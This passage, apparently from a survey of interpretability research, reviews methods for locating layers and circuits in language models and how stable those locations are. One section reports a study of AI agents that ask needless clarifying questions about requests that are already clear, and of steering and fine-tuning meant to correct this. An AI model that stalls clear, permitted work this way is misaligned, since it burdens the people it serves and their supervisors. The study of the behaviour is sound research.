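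Jing and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose a strength for each intervention or to leave the model alone. On 100 new cases, compared with always using the same fixed strength, this reduced the rate of damage to related facts from 6.0% to 1.8% when suppressing an answer and from 5.2% to 2.2% when strengthening one. It needed about 2.6 trials per intervention, while a full search over strengths needed 26. Much of the improvement came from not intervening, which the method chose about 40–45% of the time. Compared with never intervening, the gain was small for suppression and not clearly above zero for strengthening.

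These outcomes are changes in answer margins, and the researchers did not find that steering reliably corrected wrong generated answers. In a small additional study, the trial measurements also predicted the results of ROME edits poorly. Someone who plans to change the weights would need a different kind of trial, such as a few test edits.

### Locating an agent's needless questions

The same argument applies to failures of behaviour. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied AI agents that ask for clarification when the request is already clear. For instance, a user asks the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which one even though there is only one.

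The researchers wrote pairs of tasks with the same instruction but different items in the workspace, so that the instruction was clear in one task and ambiguous in the other. A fixed rule simulated a human supervisor by flagging each needless question. Two human annotators checked samples of the results and mostly agreed with them. Only five of the thirteen model families considered were suitable. The others asked questions almost every time, almost never asked any, or could not keep to the reply format.

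At each layer, Zavattari and colleagues trained a probe on the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would ask or act. They then moved the activation along the probe's direction, past the average for cases where the model acted. At the layer that worked best on training examples, this turned 72–100% of needless questions in new examples into actions. That layer was between 55% and 81% of the way through the model, and its depth in one model family did not reliably predict its depth in another.

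The researchers tested random directions only at a milder setting, which moved the activation just to the average for acting. At that setting, random directions changed almost nothing, while the learned direction flipped only 12–20% of the questions in four model families and 75% in the fifth, Phi-4. The learned direction's advantage over random ones was therefore much smaller than readers would infer from the headline figures.

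A second probe detected whether the request was ambiguous, also with high accuracy. In four of the five families, it showed that the model represented the request as clear even when the model went on to ask a question. Shifting this representation further toward "clear" removed at most one of 74 questions in Qwen2.5-3B and none of 76 in Gemma 2 2B. This undermines premise 2 for locations found by probing, since these two models did not seem to use the information to determine whether to ask. Improving their ability to detect ambiguity would probably not have stopped the questions.

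### Training only the located layers

To make the correction permanent, Zavattari and colleagues trained two versions of each model on the supervisor's corrections, together with the model's own replies where it had behaved well. Both used LoRA. One version could change only a band of layers around the located one, such as layers 24–31 of Qwen2.5-3B's 36, and the other could change every layer. Each had to meet four criteria:

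- The supervisor had to intervene at most half as often.
- The supervisor's total burden had to fall by at least half.
- The model could ask at most 10 fewer of about 100 questions that really were needed.
- Its score on a short test of general ability could fall by at most 5 points.

The table shows how many training runs met all four:

| Model | Located band | All layers | Main problem with the located band |
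|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | None |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Never asked, even when the request was ambiguous |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Asked 12–15 fewer needed questions |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Asked 51–92 fewer needed questions |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Reduced the supervisor's burden too little |

Training every layer of Qwen removed 11–14 needed questions, while training only the located layers stayed within the limit, as premise 5 predicts. In Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Nemo, training only the located layers damaged the related behaviour more than training every layer did. Locating the decision correctly was therefore not enough to make a selective correction in these three models.

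Phi-4's failures are less serious than they look. The supervisor's burden is the number of examples watched plus twice the number of interventions, divided by the total number of examples. In the first run, the supervisor watched 61 of 200 examples and intervened in 10, for a burden of 81/200, or 0.405. Training cut the model's total failures from 28 to 10 but reduced the burden by only 28%, because most of the burden came from watching.

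The width of the band may matter as much as its location. Training three layers of Gemma was not enough to teach it the correction. Training 8 to 12 layers taught it never to ask, and it learned to ask when the request was ambiguous only when the band covered 18 of its 26 layers. The researchers did not train a band of the same width elsewhere in the model, as Shao and colleagues partly did when they compared segments for fine-tuning, so they can't rule out that even Qwen's success came from training fewer layers rather than the right ones.

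### Two rules that failed to predict success

Zavattari and colleagues tried to use measurements taken beforehand to predict which kind of training would work. They wrote their predictions in their own notes before seeing each test's results, but they say this was not preregistration because nobody outside the team can confirm the timing.

The first rule used a second direction, which separated activations under a system prompt to always ask from those under a system prompt to never ask. Its cosine similarity with the direction that controlled needless questions was 0.12 in Qwen, which is nearly a right angle, and 0.52 in Gemma. The researchers reasoned that a narrow edit could change needless questions alone only if the two directions were distinct. By this rule, OLMo-3, with a similarity of 0.07, should have behaved like Qwen, but training the band failed and training all layers succeeded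 in all three runs.

The second rule used depth. The located layer was about 80% of the way through Qwen and Gemma but 53% of the way through OLMo-3, so the researchers suggested that edits in the middle of a model would make it ask fewer needed questions. Both rules correctly predicted that training the band would fail in Mistral Nemo, so that result favored neither. For Phi-4, the first rule predicted that training the band would pass every criterion, and the second predicted that the model would lose too many needed questions. In the first run, the model lost nine, which was within the limit, but missed the target for reducing the burden. Both predictions were wrong, and the researchers decided not to fit a third rule to the same five families.

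The two later Phi-4 runs make that verdict less clear. In one, the model stopped asking 11 needed questions, as the depth rule predicted. In the other, the band passed all four criteria, as the first rule predicted. OLMo-3 is still good evidence against the first rule because its results were the same in every run, but Phi-4's results vary too much between runs to show whether the depth rule holds. Without a reliable rule, an engineer would have to train both versions and count how many needed questions each one still asks.

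## How well located layers agree across samples, methods and analysts

Just as Phi-4's results varied between training runs, the choice of layers can vary with the prompts, the method, the model family and the analyst reading the plots. Agreement in one of these respects is weak evidence of agreement in the others. For instance, a boundary fixed at one quarter of the depth is the same for every sample and analyst, but it may not match any measured boundary.

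Most of the evidence on new samples concerns circuits, which are finer than layers.

### Measuring the overlap between circuits

To find a circuit, researchers score every connection, or edge, between components such as attention heads and MLPs. For a prompt $x$, the score of edge $e$ is the change in the output when that edge carries its activation from a corrupted prompt $x'$ and everything else stays as it was:

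$$S(e) = Y\big(x, a_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, a_e(x)\big)$$

Here $a_e$ is the activation on the edge and $Y$ measures the model's preference for the right answer. In the Greater-Than task, for example, the model must continue "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32, and the corrupted prompt has a different starting year. Researchers average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages.

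The Jaccard index compares two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one sample of prompts gives edges a, b, c and d and another gives b, c, d and e, the circuits share three of five edges and the index is 0.6. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges.

The index depends on the size of the circuits. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers it to 5/7, or 0.71, while replacing ten edges in a 100-edge circuit lowers it only to 90/110, or 0.82. Two circuits of different sizes can't score 1, even if one contains the other. A 10-edge circuit inside a 28-edge one scores 0.36.

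### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first measured how much edge scores vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact score typically varied by about half its mean. Exact scores take a separate run for each edge and prompt, so most researchers use edge attribution patching, which estimates the scores from gradients. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean.

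The averages can be reliable even when results vary widely between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 400 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a circuit keeps only the edges with the highest averages, and edges with nearly equal averages can easily change rank between samples.

The researchers used bootstrap resampling to measure the effect on circuits. They drew 100 datasets from the original one with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and repeated the search on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They ran these tests on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

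| Change in the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling alone therefore changed a large part of the circuit. The order of the rows is odd, because two bootstrap samples from one dataset should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size, so the first two rows may differ in something besides the source of the prompts. The paraphrasing row leaves out one of the three tasks, subject-verb agreement. In instruction-tuned Llama, circuits for that task disagreed with the full model on about three-quarters of prompts, so leaving it out probably makes the paraphrasing results look better.

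Méloux and colleagues found more variation in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small and concluded that reliable circuits are harder to find in larger models. But the Llama models have only about 1 billion parameters and come from a different family than GPT-2, so size may not be the reason.

The search settings also made a big difference to which circuits were found. The researchers ran seven configurations on Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and six of the resulting circuits had an error of 19–20%. One of the six had 28 edges and another had 10, and their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only three. Circuits with little in common can therefore reproduce a model's answers about equally well. On a task about identifying the recipient in a sentence, the overlap was often just as low, but those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Instability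 matters less there because none of the circuits explains the behaviour.

The circuits found in GPT-2 small also changed with the strength of the random noise that the researchers added to token embeddings to corrupt the prompts. Causal tracing uses the same kind of noise to locate facts, so it is worth checking whether a trace peaks at the same layer at several noise strengths.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Because the index is so sensitive to circuit size, a six-edge circuit would pass only if most samples returned it unchanged.

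### Reducing the variation

Some of the instability comes from the way gradient methods estimate scores. The usual improved method, EAP-IG, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps and averages the gradient $g_k$ over them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step:

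$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 1 in the first step, where the gradient is 4, and from 1 to 10 in the second, where the gradient is 1. CEAP gives the activation's actual contribution, $4 \times 1 + 1 \times 9 = 13$. EAP-IG gives $5 \times (4+1) = 25$, because it treats the activation as moving by 5 in each step.

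For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the circuits from each pair of samples. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped more than those found with EAP-IG or about as much, and the two methods' circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. So a better estimate can reduce the variation between samples, but doesn't always.

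Some variation between circuits comes from the model. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small, and the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They also saw different circuits for different templates in two other tasks and in Pythia 160M. Averaging over several templates would then give a circuit that depends on the mix of templates. Training the model to use sparser connections did not clearly solve the problem.

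This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrased prompts. The results may differ because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which could hide differences between individual prompts. Wu and colleagues also suggest that language models may be inherently hard to steer, since nobody can test every template. That conclusion needs separate evidence, because an intervention may work even when the circuit behind it changes.

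### Different edges, similar steering vectors

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (*CircuitSteer*, 2026) measured the stability of both the circuit and the intervention. The circuit's edges connect sparse-autoencoder features in different layers that are active on the same prompts and point in similar directions. They keep the edges that are more common in examples of the target behaviour than in contrasting examples. At each layer, the steering vector is the average direction of the features on those edges.

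They repeated the search in Gemma 2 2B with two random seeds, each of which drew different examples:

| Behaviour | Edge overlap | Feature overlap | Cosine between steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.765 | 0.861 | 0.898 |
| Sycophancy | 0.579 | 0.622 | 0.969 |

The reduction in each behaviour was also nearly the same for both seeds. The Jaccard index and the cosine use different scales, so the vectors' higher scores do not by themselves show that the vectors are more stable than the circuits. If two circuits each use ten features at a layer, all at right angles to one another, and share eight of them, their Jaccard index is 8/12, or 0.67, while the cosine between the averages of their features is 0.80. By this calculation, the feature overlaps in the table would give cosines of about 0.93 and 0.77 even if the replaced features pointed in unrelated directions. The toxicity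 vectors were no more stable than this, but the sycophancy vectors were much more stable, which suggests that their replacement features pointed in similar directions to the original ones.

Two seeds give only one pair to compare, which may have been unusually close. In another experiment, Saadatinia and colleagues compared circuits from two random splits of the data with the circuit from their original split. The edge overlap was 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy, and the cosines were 0.83 and 0.77. The behavioural results match those of the two seeds exactly, so the two experiments probably report the same runs.

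They also kept the examples of the behaviour fixed and changed only the contrasting examples:

| Behaviour | New contrasting examples | Edge overlap | Cosine | Reduction (originally) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Same source | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 (0.167) |
| Toxicity | Unrelated web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 (0.167) |
| Sycophancy | Same source | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 (0.070) |
| Sycophancy | Unrelated web text | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 (0.070) |

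For toxicity, steering kept about 70% of its effect after nearly all the circuit's edges had changed. An intervention can therefore be repeatable even if its circuit isn't, but not always. For sycophancy, steering lost most of its effect with new examples from the same source.

None of these figures measures agreement about layers, because two circuits can share no edges and still use the same layers. For example, one circuit might connect head 3 in layer 4 to head 7 in layer 9, while another connects head 5 in layer 4 to head 1 in layer 9. CircuitSteer also can't show whether new data would lead to different layers, because the researchers searched only layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma.

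When each analysis chooses a single layer, the distance between two choices is more useful than the Jaccard index, which is 0 whether the choices are layers 14 and 15 or layers 14 and 30. There is little direct evidence on this distance. On one small model, CircuitProbe's early block started at the same layer for every calibration set tried. But the peak of a causal trace moved by up to eight layers when the wording of a fact changed.

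Researchers who have stored a layer sweep's result for each validation question at each layer can measure the sweep's stability without running the model again. With 50 questions, for example, they can resample the questions 1,000 times and record which layer scores best each time. If layer 14 scores best 400 times and layer 15 does so 350 times, they have found a good region but can't reliably choose between the two layers.

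### Three methods on Qwen2.5-7B

Three of the approaches from earlier sections cover Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. Only the last two rows give exact values for this model. The first row is the average stage lengths from eight models scaled to 28 layers, and the second is two-thirds of 28.

| Method | What it locates | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Lombardo and colleagues | Two bends in a curve of tuned-lens similarity | About 6 and 22 |
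| Haim and McNamee | The point where steering the answer overtakes steering the prompt | About 19 |
| CircuitProbe | Blocks predicted to help when run twice | 6–10 and 24–26 |
| Duplication trials | Blocks that helped when run twice | 3–5 (Panuganti), 8–11 (Broadway) |

Some of these numbers look close, since CircuitProbe's early block starts near the first bend and its late block lies within the last stage. But CircuitProbe's scores depend largely on the size of the updates, which Lombardo and colleagues found grows sharply in the last stage. The match could therefore reflect only where updates are large, and is not evidence that those layers perform a particular function.

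The steering transition is about three layers before the second bend. At this depth, the bends in individual models typically differed from the average by about two layers, so the two boundaries could be closer than the table shows. But a gap of three layers would be weak evidence that they mark the same division. Half of the model's 28 layers lie within three layers of a bend (layer 6 or 22), so a boundary placed at random would come that close half the time.

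Deeper models would provide a better test. Across the Qwen2.5 family, the second bend stayed nearly the same number of layers from the end. If the steering transition instead stays two-thirds of the way through the model, the gap between the two boundaries should grow with depth. In a 64-layer model, the bend would be near layer 58 and the transition near layer 43.

Hu and colleagues' cosine and KL measures of effective depth behave much like this. The gap between their estimates grew from 5–8 layers in the 28-layer Qwen2.5 model to 12–17 in the 64-layer one. The two measures seem to track different changes in the model, even though their estimates look fairly similar in a small one.

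In the duplication trials, Panuganti and Broadway tested the same kind of intervention on the same model, but their preferred blocks don't overlap. They tried different sets of blocks and used different questions. Running both sets on the same questions would show whether the model has several useful blocks or whether one of the choices did well by chance on a small test.

### Using a rule in another family

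A procedure for finding layers may work in another model family without finding layers at the same relative depth. CircuitSteer provides some evidence that the procedure itself can transfer. Saadatinia and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5-27B with the same edge-selection thresholds they had used for Gemma and Llama. At one of the stronger settings, it lowered the toxicity score by 0.419, compared with 0.383 for ordinary steering vectors at several layers, and the text stayed fluent. They tested only toxicity in this model. The layers that suit each family could still differ, so knowing them for one family might not help with the next.

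Evidence for a depth shared across model families is mixed. Kim and Han found that a fixed depth worked well for detecting properties of prompts in five families. But in the experiments on needless questions, the best depth for changing the behaviour in one family did not reliably predict the best depth in another. Lombardo and colleagues' stages also lengthened at different rates in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2.

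A fair test would settle the rule using some model families, then use it to predict the best layer in a new family before anyone runs a sweep on that family. As with the steering scores, the prediction should do better than choosing the layer at a fixed relative depth.

### Layers chosen by hand

Researchers who choose layers by hand may read them off a curve, follow earlier work, or use layers that have a published sparse autoencoder. They may also try a few layers and keep the one that gives the clearest result.

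*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice of this last kind. The researchers steered five models towards irrelevant topics and counted how often a model stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 3.8% of responses, and each of the four smaller models in less than 1%.

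The researchers aimed to steer each model about 60% of the way through. For Gemma 2 27B, autoencoders existed only for layers 10, 22 and 34. They ran every experiment at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because the model recovered more often there. For Llama 3.3 70B, the autoencoder came from layer 50, but they steered at layer 33 because the results were better and easier to interpret. They acknowledge that choosing layers after seeing favourable results could introduce bias. They say that they chose layer 33 before running the main ablation experiments.

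Chance is unlikely to explain the result in Llama 3.3 70B, because a rate of 3.8% in 4,877 responses has a standard error of only about 0.3 points. The comparison between models is a bigger concern, because the researchers steered the two largest models at 41% and 48% of the depth, after looking at results from more than one layer, and the other three at about 60%. Llama 3.1 8B might also recover more often if steered at an earlier layer. But the choice of layer can't fully explain the differences between models, since Gemma 2 27B had a similar advantage and still recovered in less than 1% of responses.

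McKenzie and colleagues also ran a control with vectors from Wikipedia articles, taken from the layer where they steered. The recovery rate was 3.6%, so the mismatch between layers 50 and 33 doesn't seem to cause the behaviour. But this control doesn't show what happens at other layers.

The choice of layers for a baseline can also change which method looks better. In the main CircuitSteer experiments on Gemma 2 2B, ordinary steering vectors at layers 23–25 reduced toxicity by 0.070, compared with 0.113 for CircuitSteer. When Saadatinia and colleagues moved the ordinary vectors to CircuitSteer's own layers, the reduction rose to 0.232, about twice CircuitSteer's. However, only two of the seven steering strengths kept the text fluent at those layers, and no setting was usable for sycophancy.

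### Hand-found circuits and automatic searches

In an older comparison of human and automatic results, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for circuits, which researchers had previously done by hand (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*). For the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, their algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found.

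This is good evidence that an algorithm can recover what people found, but weaker evidence that the circuit is the right one, because the hand-found circuit served as the standard. The comparison also doesn't show whether a second team, working by hand without seeing the first team's answer, would have found the same edges. When Méloux and colleagues varied the settings of newer algorithms on the same task and model, they got many different circuits.

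### Testing whether analysts agree

No published study seems to have measured how well analysts agree when they choose layers. The comparison of human and automatic names for reasoning clusters involved one person and concerned passages of text rather than layers.

A fairly simple experiment could measure how well analysts agree. About twenty analysts would receive the same unlabelled plots for several models. For each model, they would mark any stage boundary they saw and choose one layer to steer for a stated behaviour. Some should know the published accounts of stages and others should not, since people who have read the same papers may agree for that reason alone. Repeating a few plots with different colours and scales would show how consistent each analyst is. Including artificial curves that change steadily would show how often analysts mark a boundary where none exists.

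How well analysts agree will probably depend on how the task is worded. In the steering-resistance experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, language models used as judges agreed in 90–96% of cases on whether a response contained an explicit restart. When the researchers asked a judge to rate gradual recovery instead, a human reader gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to the responses that the judge had scored 8 or higher. Analysts may likewise agree on where a curve is highest but disagree on where a model "begins to form its prediction".

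The results should be compared with chance. Two people who choose at random from 28 layers will differ by 9.3 layers on average. If both avoid the outer layers and choose at random from the middle 14, they will differ by only 4.6 on average. An average difference of four or five layers could reflect a shared habit of choosing near the middle. The experimenters should also apply a computed rule to resampled data from the same models, to see whether the layers it selects vary less than the analysts' choices.

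Finally, they should steer at every chosen layer and at a fixed depth, using new prompts and the same search over strengths. The results would show whether disagreement between analysts matters in practice, since two layers six apart may work equally well. They would also show whether the chosen layers work better than the fixed depth, which agreement between analysts doesn't guarantee.
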